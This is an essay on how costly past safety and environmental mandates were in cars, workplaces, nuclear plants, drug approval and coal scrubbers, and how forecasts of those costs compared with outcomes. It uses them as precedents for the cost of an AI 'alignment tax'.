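Huebner and Gasser (1973), in *Energy and the Automobile*, predicted that cars would keep losing fuel economy and acceleration through 1976. Instead, fuel economy rose sharply in 1975, the same year the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide fell by about half. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so carmakers could tune the engine for efficiency again.

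Austin and Hellman (1974), in *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models*, used the EPA's emission tests to compare the fuel economy of 1974 and 1975 cars. With the mix of models held constant, the 1975 cars went 13.8% further on a gallon. Better emission systems and engine tuning accounted for 11.5 percentage points of that. General Motors, which sold about 40% of the cars, improved its fuel economy by 28% through the tuning that catalysts allowed.

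Fleming and Campbell also put the catalytic converters back on six of their retuned cars, one of each model, and found no statistically significant loss of fuel economy. Average hydrocarbon emissions fell to 0.68 grams per mile and carbon monoxide to 2.74, well within the 1976 limits, but nitrogen oxides stayed at 6.63, more than twice the limit of 3.1. So by 1976 makers could remove hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide with almost no loss of fuel economy, and nearly all of the remaining loss came from controlling nitrogen oxides.

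The three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants, had the potential to end that trade-off. The Academy committee noted that it works best with almost exactly as much air as the fuel needs to burn completely, a mixture that also gives good drivability and nearly the best fuel economy. But the catalyst needed a mixture within 1% of the target, while good carburettors held it only to within about 3%, and less closely during hard acceleration. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust could guide an electronic fuel-injection system in correcting the mixture, but the sensors then available lasted only a few hours in a car. Another design, with a separate catalyst for nitrogen oxides, wore out quickly. In one test Chevrolet, this catalyst removed 78% of the nitrogen oxides when new and 27% after 13,000 miles.

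By 1981 most carmakers had solved enough of these problems to switch to three-way catalysts, but White estimates that the fuel penalty returned to 7% that year, when the stricter limit on nitrogen oxides took effect. Cars ran better, but the new technology offset only part of the fuel penalty from the much tighter limits.

Catalysts also forced drivers to switch to unleaded petrol, because lead ruins them. Cantwell and colleagues estimated that using leaded petrol instead would save 6 to 10% of the crude oil, a difference that miles per gallon doesn't measure. But unleaded petrol made spark plugs and exhaust systems last longer. Chen and colleagues cite two estimates of the buyer's net saving from fitting catalysts in 1975, $65 and $310 per car.

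### What lost drivability was worth

An engine that stalls at traffic lights imposes a loss with no direct price, but used-car prices can show what buyers would pay to avoid it. Ohta and Griliches point out in *Automobile Prices and Quality* that the supply of used cars is more or less fixed, so their prices depend mainly on demand.

Suppose cars normally lose a quarter of their value each year, and a used 1972 sedan sells for $2,250. The 1973 version should then sell for $3,000. If it sells for only $2,800, buyers consider it $200 worse than the older design. Subtracting the cost of its extra fuel use from that $200 gives an estimate of how much buyers valued the lost drivability.

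Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, were the first to put a value on lost drivability. They developed a statistical method to infer this value and applied it to the standards of 1972 to 1981. Under the first standards of the 1970s, lost drivability cost buyers more than either the control equipment or the extra fuel. Under later standards, better technology let makers raise the quality of their cars while reducing emissions, so those standards added much less cost than people had believed. Chen and colleagues, who also draw on the study, say that costs were highest just after a new rule because makers had little time to comply, so they bought tooling for stopgap designs and had only a few years of production in which to recover the expense.

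The result for the early standards implies a rough minimum for the total burden on a 1973 or 1974 car. By 1974, the emission equipment added since 1967 made up about 2% of the car's price, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that Gordon converts into percentages. White's fuel penalty was worth about another 2.5%. If lost drivability was a bigger loss than either, the total was at least 7%, and counting only the equipment would miss more than two thirds of it. The total may have been well above 7%, but it was almost certainly far below 100%, because Americans bought a record number of new cars in 1973, and few would have bought a car that had lost all its value to emission controls.

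Estimates of this kind are fragile, though. Every maker had to meet a new standard in the same model year, and Gordon warns that price regressions cannot handle a change that reaches all models at once. Comparing one model year with another brings in everything else that changed between them. The 1974 models, for example, had an unpopular interlock that kept the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Buyers may have paid less for those cars more because of the interlock than because of the engine.

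The oil shocks of 1973–74 and 1979 are a bigger problem. When petrol prices jumped, used-car buyers paid less for large cars that used a lot of fuel, including many built under the early emission standards. Separating that discount from the value of lost drivability requires an assumption about what buyers expected petrol to cost in later years.

Higher petrol prices and new fuel-economy rules also changed which cars Americans bought. According to Chen and colleagues, production of small cars rose from under a million to about 4.5 million in three years of the late 1970s. General Motors redesigned its full-sized cars for 1977, making the Pontiac Catalina 738 pounds lighter and roomier inside. Such a car could hold its value better than an older one even if its emission controls were no better.

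Price controls on new cars in the early 1970s add more noise. Gordon's index of used-car prices, adjusted for quality and measured against new-car prices, rose 21% between 1970 and 1972, and Gordon suspects the controls were partly responsible. A change that large could easily hide a drivability loss worth a few percent of a car's price, or make the loss look much larger than it was.

It is also unclear how much the emission rules contributed to the later recovery. Some European cars already had electronic fuel injection in the early 1970s, and it gave small cars more power and better fuel economy at high speed. If American makers would have adopted it anyway, the smoother cars of the 1980s don't show that the performance penalty had disappeared, because cars with the same technology and no emission limits might have been better still.

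## How forecasts of mandate costs compared with what was later paid

In 1972, the EPA forecast a far larger fuel penalty for 1975 and 1976 cars than White later estimated. Part of the gap is due to a policy change rather than bad forecasting. The government postponed the limits planned for those years and set looser ones in the meantime, so carmakers never had to meet the limits the EPA had assumed.

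If people usually overestimate the cost of safety rules, a forecast that alignment will double the cost of AI should be lowered. Economists have checked a few dozen past forecasts against actual costs, and their results justify a smaller reduction than the best-known cases suggest.

### How a before-and-after comparison works

Researchers compare the estimate an agency published when it issued a rule with a later study of what companies spent. Both numbers are partly hypothetical, because even afterwards someone has to guess what companies would have done without the rule. Both usually cover only direct spending. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50% higher than direct spending.

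Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. It forecasts a total cost of $20 million for a daily reduction of 7,500 units, or $2,667 per unit. If each plant pays only $100,000, the forecast was double the actual cost, both in total and per unit. If each plant pays the expected $200,000 but was emitting only 50 units a day to begin with, the total cost matches the forecast. The daily reduction, however, is only 2,500 units, so each unit costs $8,000, three times the forecast.

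*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. For the other 11, the forecast was about right or the data were inconclusive. But the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often forecast unit costs accurately, and they overestimated them about as often as they underestimated them.

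An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives a fuller breakdown for 25 rules. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's range or within 25% of its single estimate.

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
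| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than planned. Unit cost is therefore the better guide for alignment. If a mandate cost little because half the developers ignored it, we would learn little from its total cost about what an aligned system costs.

Agencies overestimated the unit cost of 12 of the 25 rules. Seven of those 12 were among the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road tolls. Among the other 17 rules, the forecast was too high for five and too low for six. So the record gives little reason to adjust a cost forecast downward for a mandate without such incentives.

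In each of ten other surveys, cost forecasts exceeded later estimates more often than not, though the surveys mix regulators, industries and periods. None of this work covers rules that governments dropped as too expensive, because the costs of those rules were never estimated again. The evidence is therefore thinnest for forecasts high enough to stop a rule, which most resemble forecasts of a substantial alignment tax.

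### The vinyl chloride limit of 1974

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas. In October 1974 OSHA cut the average concentration of the gas that workers could breathe over a shift from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry and OSHA's own consultant had argued that plants couldn't meet such a limit. The consultant made the most credible forecast, a total cost of about $1 billion in 1974 dollars, including new equipment, replacement of lost capacity and higher running costs.

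Plants complied fully within 18 months and spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. These figures come from *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that then served Congress. Plants made mostly expected changes, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation, but an unexpected "stripping" process reached the market within a year and both reduced exposure and made PVC production more efficient.

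OSHA's vinyl chloride limit is one of the best precedents for a technology-forcing rule. A federal appeals court upheld it in January 1975 and accepted that OSHA could require controls the industry wasn't yet using. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, the judges focused on the danger to the 6,500 workers and only briefly discussed whether companies could comply. The actual cost was roughly $35,000 to $43,000 per worker.

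Even so, a very large alignment tax would still be substantial if the forecast were four times too high. If someone forecasts that alignment will make a system ten times as expensive, a markup of 900%, and the true markup is a quarter of that, alignment still adds 225% to the system's cost.

The Office of Technology Assessment also checked several later OSHA rules. Each row below uses the dollars of a single year.

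| Rule | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 (per year) | $280 million | $83 million |
| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 (capital spending) | $150 million | at most $20 million |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 (per year) | $23.7 million | slightly more |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 (per year) | $11.4 million | $6.0 million |

The two largest gaps in this table have different explanations. Textile mills were modernising anyway to compete with foreign companies, and the new machines produced less dust. Lead smelters spent little because they mostly relied on respirators and hygiene instead of installing the equipment OSHA had in mind. In 1994, lead levels in the air at most plants still exceeded even the older, looser limit.

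### Airbag forecasts

In the 1970s and early 1980s, estimates of what an airbag would cost a car buyer ranged from about $200 to $2,000 in 2002 dollars. An Access Magazine article put carmakers' figures at about 2.5 times those of regulators and insurers. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), the fuller study behind that article, gives averages of $1,032 for carmakers and $474 for regulators and insurers for estimates made between 1976 and 1982, a ratio of about 2.2.

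Much of the disagreement was about how many airbags carmakers would produce. In 1982 Ford estimated that airbags would cost $419 per car if nearly all cars had them, but $1,476 if Ford made only 200,000 a year. General Motors' estimate rose from $344 to $1,036 when it assumed 400,000. NHTSA estimated $200 for nearly universal airbags, so on the same assumption Ford's estimate was only about 2.1 times as high and General Motors' about 1.7 times. The carmakers had some reason to assume low volumes, because the proposed rule let them fit automatic seat belts instead.

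Carmakers also used generous markups. In most of their estimates from 1978 and 1979, Ford and General Motors multiplied the manufacturing cost by 2.6 to 2.8 to get a retail price. John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, argued that the company had departed from its usual accounting because it opposed the rule.

The gap lasted into the 1990s. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, found that NHTSA estimated the cost of a driver's airbag at $220, while the industry estimated about $500. It attributed the difference to assumptions about volumes, markups and parts, and noted that the two sides shared little cost information. A teardown of a 1992 Ford Crown Victoria put the cost of its driver's airbag at $251 in 2002 dollars, or about $200 at the time. If the earlier estimates are also in dollars of roughly that date, NHTSA's was close to the teardown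 figure and the industry's was more than double it.

Access Magazine illustrates the fall in airbag costs with two figures that differ by 85%, but one is a retail price and the other is a production cost. Ford charged $1,233 for an optional airbag on its 1987 and 1988 Tempo and Topaz, and sold the option at a loss on about 13,000 cars. The driver's airbag on a 2000 Taurus cost about $190 to produce at 250,000 units a year, which must be doubled to give a retail price, according to the magazine. Both figures are in 2002 dollars.

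Abeles and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, using teardown estimates at similar production volumes. The estimated cost of a Ford driver's airbag fell 54%, from $391 in 1988, at 350,000 units a year, to about $180 in 2000, at 250,000. (They treat the $180 as a retail figure, which conflicts with the magazine's advice to double it.) The 54% drop somewhat understates the progress, because the airbags of 2000 were also safer and more reliable.

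### The learning curve

The cost of airbags fell partly because manufacturers made more of them each year, which spread the cost of factories and design over more units. Suppliers told Congress in 1979 that a driver's bag and inflator would cost 62% less at 100,000 units than at 13,000, and 75% less at 900,000.

The learning curve describes a separate effect, in which unit cost falls as a maker's total output to date grows. Engineers simplify the design, workers make fewer mistakes and suppliers find cheaper parts. Early airbag systems used three or four mechanical crash sensors, for example, while by 1998 half of them used a single electronic one. The usual formula is

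Y = A × X^b

where Y is the cost of a unit, X is the number of units made so far, A is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. Abeles and colleagues estimated b at about −0.2 for airbags. Each doubling of total output then multiplies the cost by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, so the next unit is 13% cheaper.

If the 100,000th airbag costs $1,000, the 200,000th costs about $870 and the 400,000th about $760. After ten doublings, at roughly 100 million airbags, the cost falls to $250. Abeles and colleagues had few data points and offered their curve only as an illustration. The curve also can't fully separate learning from the effect of larger annual volumes, since the two grew together.

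Cumulative output doubles quickly at first when a government requires the equipment on every car. Only about 220,000 of the roughly 10 million cars sold in the United States for model year 1988 had a driver's airbag, and ten years later all new cars did. But reducing a markup from 900% to 100% means cutting the extra cost to a ninth, which takes about 59,000 times as much cumulative output if b is −0.2.

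Learning lowers the percentage markup for a safety measure only if the measure gets cheaper faster than the rest of the product. If both get cheaper at the same rate, the markup doesn't change. The cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling fast, so learning reduces the alignment tax only if the cost of alignment falls even faster.

### Why forecasts miss

Chen and colleagues found that regulators' forecasts of emission control costs were typically too low and carmakers' too high, with the carmakers further off. They cite a comparison by the EPA, which was assessing its own forecasts as well as the carmakers'. The EPA's forecasts were within 20% of actual costs, while carmakers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high.

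The obvious explanation for high industry forecasts is strategy, since a company that opposes a rule gains by making it look expensive. California's standard for low-emission cars is a striking case. The state's air regulator predicted an extra cost of $170 per car in 1990 and lowered that to $114 by 1994, when the industry's figure was $788. The regulator's survey in 1998 found an actual cost of $83. (Another study of the outcome got a very different number, mainly because it treated indirect costs differently.)

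If a forecast markup of 900% were as inflated as the carmakers' estimates, the actual markup would be about 95%, just under the threshold for a substantial alignment tax. But many people who forecast large alignment taxes are safety researchers, who don't have a carmaker's motive to exaggerate costs.

A company can also forecast high costs honestly, because a small producer spreads fixed costs over fewer sales. *Regulating Chrysler Out of Business?* (Clarkson, Kadlec and Laffer, *Regulation*, 1979) gives the example of a device that costs $5,000 to develop and $10 to make. A company that sells 100 cars must charge $60 for the device, while one that sells 300 needs to charge only about $27. Regulators disbelieved Chrysler's estimates for catalytic converters, which were consistently well above those of General Motors, but both companies may have been right. A fixed cost of developing alignment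 techniques would likewise burden a small AI developer more than a large one.

Companies also have little reason to look for the cheapest method before a rule is final. An engineer asked what compliance would cost may quote the price of equipment already on the market. Agencies often do the same, because they may have to defend the rule in court and need to point to proven technology. Once the rule is final, companies use something cheaper if they can find it. In 1986, when experts estimated the cost of phasing out the refrigerant CFC-12, nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a. Most new American car air conditioners contained HFC-134a from 1991.

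Harrington and colleagues add that agencies correct errors unevenly. If an estimate is far too low, the industry complains and the agency revises it, but nobody complains as loudly about one that is far too high. Agencies also soften rules at the last minute without updating the estimate, so the published cost is for a stricter rule than the one companies have to follow.

Delay also makes forecasts harder to judge. An industry that predicts ruinous costs, wins a postponement and later complies cheaply may have needed the extra years to find a cheaper method. Its forecast can look like a false alarm even though immediate compliance might have cost nearly what it predicted. The airbag dispute lasted about two decades, so anyone who expects AI to advance quickly has reason to be careful about drawing lessons from cases like it.

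### When costs rise instead

Costs also sometimes exceed the forecast. The third brake light required on cars from 1986 cost about twice what NHTSA had predicted, though it was still cheap. The EPA's 1988 forecast of the cost of phasing out CFCs was too low, partly because governments later agreed to a faster schedule, which forced companies to act before cheaper substitutes were ready.

The EPA's ban on the pesticide aldicarb is a more worrying precedent. The agency expected the ban to cost $135 million in total and correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but those substitutes controlled potato pests much less well than it had assumed. A virus then spread through the crop and alone may have caused more than $100 million in losses, although potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. The EPA later allowed the pesticide again in some places. A forecast of the alignment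 tax could fail in the same way if it is right about the cost of the safer design but overestimates how well that design will work.

Regulators can design mandates to allow for wrong cost forecasts. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, draws on the EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury pollution. It recommends letting companies choose how to comply and considering an escape hatch in case costs are much higher than expected. An escape hatch makes a costly mandate easier to pass, but companies might then stop complying just when alignment proves expensive.

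Harrington and colleagues ask why governments' own projects so often run over budget if new technology so reliably makes regulation cheaper than expected. Incentives are part of the answer. An agency and its contractor both want the project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate, while companies facing a rule will object loudly to a low estimate of its cost.

Overruns can happen even when every estimate is honest. Planners choose components partly on price, and the ones that look cheapest tend to be those whose costs have been underestimated. The effect grows with uncertainty, and economists have found large overruns both in defence projects and in private projects that are the first of their kind. Experience does not always lower costs either, since the cost of nuclear plants rose as builders gained experience. An AI design that nobody has built is also the first of its kind,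 and its cost could exceed the estimate or rise with experience.

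## The most expensive safety requirements that stayed in force

A precedent for a substantial alignment tax has to come from outside the car industry, because no car rule came close to doubling the price of a car. Three American requirements imposed larger costs than any car rule and stayed in force: the safety rules for nuclear power plants, the 1962 law that makes drug companies prove their medicines work, and the sulphur limits that led coal plants to install scrubbers.

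### Nuclear power plants

Utilities that began building reactors in 1966 or 1967 paid an average of about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars, while those that began in 1974 or 1975 paid about $3,100. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study of 75 American reactors.

Some of the increase came from interest and rising prices during longer construction periods. To exclude these, the agency calculated an "overnight" cost, what each plant would have cost if the utility had built it instantly at 1982 prices. The overnight cost rose from $623 to $2,346 per kilowatt because each kilowatt took far more labour, material and equipment.

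Measured against the early reactors, later ones cost 277% more. But the early reactors already had containment buildings and federal licences, so the 277% leaves out part of the cost of making a reactor safe. It also includes cost increases from other problems that arose while the rules were tightening.

In the 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, the independent energy analyst Charles Komanoff attributed the rising cost of reactors mainly to safety rules. He compared 46 reactors, nearly all of which received construction permits between 1967 and 1971. According to the Energy Information Administration's summary, he held plant size, location and several other features constant and found that cost rose in proportion to the nuclear industry's total capacity raised to the power 0.577. Each doubling of capacity therefore made the next reactor about 49% more expensive, whereas each doubling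 of airbag output made the next airbag about 13% cheaper.

Komanoff used the industry's size as a proxy for regulation, reasoning that safety rules increase with the number of reactors. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, a think-tank review, cites a more direct measure from Komanoff's book, the number of federal regulators' guides to acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

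The proxy is flawed because almost everything about the industry grew over the same years. The Energy Information Administration tried both the industry's size and a weighted count of regulations, and neither predicted costs better than the date when construction began. If rules accumulate and management worsens steadily over the same decade, a statistical model can't separate their effects on cost.

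Coal plants are a rough control group for nuclear plants, since utilities built both in the same years and faced the same inflation. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, reported that nuclear plants cost 1.05 times as much per kilowatt as coal plants in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978, even though the later coal plants included expensive pollution controls. For plants built in the 1980s, the ratio averaged between 2 and 2.5. So a large part of the increase in nuclear costs was specific to nuclear power. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes Komanoff named, which were stricter safety requirements and companies' failure to manage construction under them.

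The Energy Information Administration's model roughly isolates the effect of the rules. With construction time and other factors held constant, overnight costs rose about 9% for each year later that construction began. The agency presumed that this increase reflected the regulations in place at the start of construction, partly offset by the industry's growing experience. At 9% a year, costs double in about eight years.

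The agency also found that reactors that took 1% longer to build cost 1.2% more, even excluding interest. On a long project, regulators had more time to change the rules, and builders then had to tear out and redo finished work. Long projects also had idle crews and poor morale. The agency could not determine how much each of these factors added to the cost.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase, although the modelled reactor design stayed the same. According to a 1988 government cost database, these indirect costs resulted from a growing number of safety standards, along with constant redesign, rigid quality requirements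 and low morale.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive gas from escaping. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase to on-site safety supervision that slowed the work and about another 30% to design changes. The rest came mostly from declining on-site performance, which no regulation directly required. In an earlier survey, for example, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

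Taken alone, the 30% implies that safety supervision raised the cost of the containment building by a little over 30%. That probably understates the cost of safety. Regulatory guides had been increasing in number for years by 1976, so the baseline already includes much of the tightening that Komanoff measured. Some of the design changes were also made for safety. Westinghouse's newer reactor relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, which requires a free-standing steel shell. The thickness of that shell was the largest single cause of the later cost increase. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of the cost of the whole plant, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of the plant.

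The best evidence for blaming management is how much costs varied between plants under the same federal rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35% less than those that hired outside managers. Komanoff's earlier sample suggested the opposite, but it included only six plants that utilities had designed and built themselves. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. According to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, ten other reactors completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost between $6,000 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

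But bad management and changing rules made each other worse. A competent builder could plan for a strict rule more easily than for one that changed halfway through construction. AEI cites a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed earlier. An MIT study, *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, called the frequent retrofits an inevitable result of how the industry had chosen to commercialise reactors, rather than blaming inefficient regulators.

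A reasonable central estimate is that the tighter rules added around 100% to the cost of reactors begun in the mid-1970s. This estimate rests mainly on the 9% annual trend, and the true figure could easily be 50% or 200%. Nuclear safety is therefore one of the few cases in which government rules may have doubled the cost of building something.

According to Reason, utilities cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982, and nobody began building another in the United States from 1978 until 2013. By 1984 the OTA, the research agency that had also studied workplace rules, described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". Regulation was one reason, along with slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates. The existing reactors kept running and still supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2019.

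The most recent large reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024. Rhodium Group reports that they were seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) now supports building more reactors and blames the owner, Georgia Power, for Vogtle's cost. Komanoff and James Boucher expect future reactors to cost about half as much per kilowatt. If they are right, current rules allow plants much cheaper than Vogtle 3 and 4.

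### Proof that medicines work

Before 1962, American drug companies had to show only that a new medicine was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over human trials. The bill gained support after thalidomide, a drug sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments.

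Companies prove that a drug works mainly through clinical trials, which compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016, from confidential company data on 106 drugs, that each approved medicine cost about $1.4 billion in direct spending, including spending on drugs that failed. Testing in humans accounted for $965 million of that, or 69%. The share falls to 57% when the cost includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, because companies pay for laboratory work years before human testing and so forgo returns on that money for longer.

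These shares mean that human testing adds between 133% and 224% to the cost of the rest of development. The law is responsible for only part of that, because companies tested drugs on people before 1962 and would still need evidence to persuade doctors and insurers without a rule. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the 1962 amendments and the way the FDA enforced them had doubled the cost of developing a new drug, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976).

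Peltzman is better known for counting the drugs that never appeared. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. (A new chemical entity is a drug with a formula that nobody has sold before.)

The decline had started before the law passed, from 63 new chemical entities in 1959 to 27 in 1962. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model fitted the years 1948 to 1962 well, including the fall after 1959. It predicted a recovery to about 41 a year, about 25 more than companies introduced.

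A model with three explanatory variables and fifteen years of data is weak evidence by itself, so it helps to compare America with Britain. In 1960–61, American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 they introduced only 0.52. Whatever reduced the number of new drugs therefore affected America much more than Britain. Peltzman points out that the comparison may understate the effect, because companies that couldn't afford American approval sometimes abandoned a drug in both countries.

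Fewer drugs would be a benefit if the missing ones were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman looked at how sales of new drugs changed over time. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they should have learned from experience and prescribed those drugs less. He estimated how much money patients had wasted by comparing any fall in demand with the trend for drugs approved under the new law. This waste was far smaller than the value of the good drugs they lost. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

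That result depends on whether doctors can tell from experience if a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients recover without treatment and a single doctor sees only a few similar cases. A useless drug can keep selling for years, and Peltzman's method would count it as valuable. Peltzman answered part of this objection by using expert ratings in place of market data and reaching the same conclusion. The 5 to 10% figure also leaves out any harm the law prevented by keeping unsafe drugs from patients.

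Later work has mostly supported the claim that the law raised costs and reduced the number of drugs. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text critical of the agency, cites a 1981 study by Wiggins that found both effects over a longer period. The law also delayed new drugs. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973 while the FDA approved none.

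People still dispute whether the requirement's costs outweighed its benefits, but Congress never went back to letting companies sell new medicines without proof that they work. According to a Cato Institute essay, policymakers and their advisers gave studies like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception." *Peltzman Revisited* finds large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020, which suggests that speed can be very valuable in an emergency.

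The drugs that were never developed matter as much to a comparison with AI as the money spent. An expensive safety requirement can make some products not worth developing, even if every product on the market looks affordable. After the 1962 law, companies concentrated on larger markets. The typical group of medicines in which they launched an important new drug accounted for 3.5% of all prescriptions, up from 1.8% before.

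### Scrubbers on coal plants

A coal plant's scrubber removes sulphur dioxide by spraying the exhaust with a mixture of water and a mineral, such as limestone, that reacts with the gas. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to tighten its sulphur dioxide limits, and the agency issued its standard for new plants in June 1979.

At about that time, SRI International estimated that a scrubber would cost $123 to $213 per kilowatt of plant capacity, depending on the design and the coal. The later government table *Average Flue Gas Desulfurization Costs, 1996 through 2007* gives average installed costs of $124 to $145 for the years up to 2005. These averages probably mix prices from several decades. In a survey of 49 projects with data from 2006, Power Magazine found an average of $319, mostly or entirely for scrubbers added to existing plants.

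A new coal plant that met the pollution limits of that period cost about $1,562 per kilowatt, according to NETL (2007), a U.S. government energy laboratory. The survey's scrubber costs are for existing plants. The World Bank's *Costs and Benefits of Installing Flue-Gas Desulfurization Units at Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2017), a study of India, assumes that a scrubber costs 30% more on an existing plant than on a new one. On that assumption, a scrubber on a new American plant would have cost about $245 per kilowatt. That is 16% of the plant's total cost, or 19% of what the plant would have cost without a scrubber.

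Without the adjustment, the markup would be 26%. Using the 2005 government average would lower it to 10%. All of these estimates put scrubbers in the middle band, 10% to 100%.

The pumps and fans in scrubbers also use 1.25 to 1.5% of the electricity the plant generates, according to the World Bank study, so the operator has to burn up to about 1.5% more coal to deliver the same power. That is much less than the 7 or 8% of extra fuel that White attributed to the strictest periods of car emission control.

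A scrubber raises the cost of electricity by a smaller percentage than it raises the cost of building the plant. NETL estimated the lifetime cost of power from a new coal plant at 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the plant runs 85% of the time and its owner must recover 15% of the capital cost each year, the scrubber adds about half a cent in capital costs. Operation and lost electricity bring the total to about 0.7 cents, raising the cost of electricity by about 12%.

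As with car emission controls, regulation caused nearly all of the cost of scrubbers, because sulphur dioxide mainly harms people who live downwind. Some utilities could have cut emissions more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states, so the cost also depended on how regulators wrote the rule. Utilities kept building coal plants with scrubbers, and nearly three decades later they were still adding them to old plants. Carbon capture would have added much more than scrubbers to the cost of a plant.

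### The three cases on one scale

The table gives rough estimates of what the rules cost, first as a markup on the stage of production they affected and then as a markup on what the customer buys.

| Requirement | Stage affected | Markup on that stage | Markup on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety rules, mid-1970s reactors compared with mid-1960s ones | Construction | about 100% | about 70% on nuclear electricity |
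| Proof that medicines work | Development of a new drug | about 100% | about 14% on medicines |
| Sulphur scrubbers | Construction | 10–26% | about 12% on coal-fired electricity |

The 70% for nuclear electricity comes from the Energy Information Administration's estimate that construction is roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so doubling construction costs adds about 70% to the total. The figure for medicines assumes that a drug company spends a quarter of its revenue on research and development, roughly the share at large companies. If the law doubled that spending, half of it, or an eighth of revenue, is due to the law. The figure leaves out the value of the drugs that companies never developed.

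Two of the three requirements reached the threshold for a substantial alignment tax at one stage of production, but none doubled the cost of the finished product. The three are better precedents for a rule that doubles the cost of training an AI model than for one that doubles the cost of everything the developer does. If a model's main expense is computation, a requirement that doubled its running cost would burden the product more than any of these did.

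The nuclear figure is also the least certain of the three, and the only one where the industry stopped ordering the product. The middle band has firmer precedents. Car buyers already pay a markup of about 17% for safety and emission equipment, close to the figures for medicines and scrubbers.

### What made the costs bearable

Electric utilities could pass on many of their costs because most of them were monopolies. State commissions set prices that let them recover approved investments and earn a return. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* argues that this system favoured expensive plants, and that utilities' profits did not fall at once when reactors disappointed, whereas those of a company with competitors would have. A scrubber that added 12% to the cost of power from one plant raised a customer's bill by less than 12%, because the bill also covered other plants and the wires.

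The same averaging reduced the effect of the nuclear increase. If reactors supply a fifth of the electricity and their power becomes 70% more expensive, the average cost of generation rises by about 14%, assuming all sources cost the same beforehand. A single utility could be much worse off, because one late reactor might account for a large share of its assets. Some utilities ran short of cash during construction, and others faced commissions reluctant to approve the sudden price increases that journalists called "rate shock".

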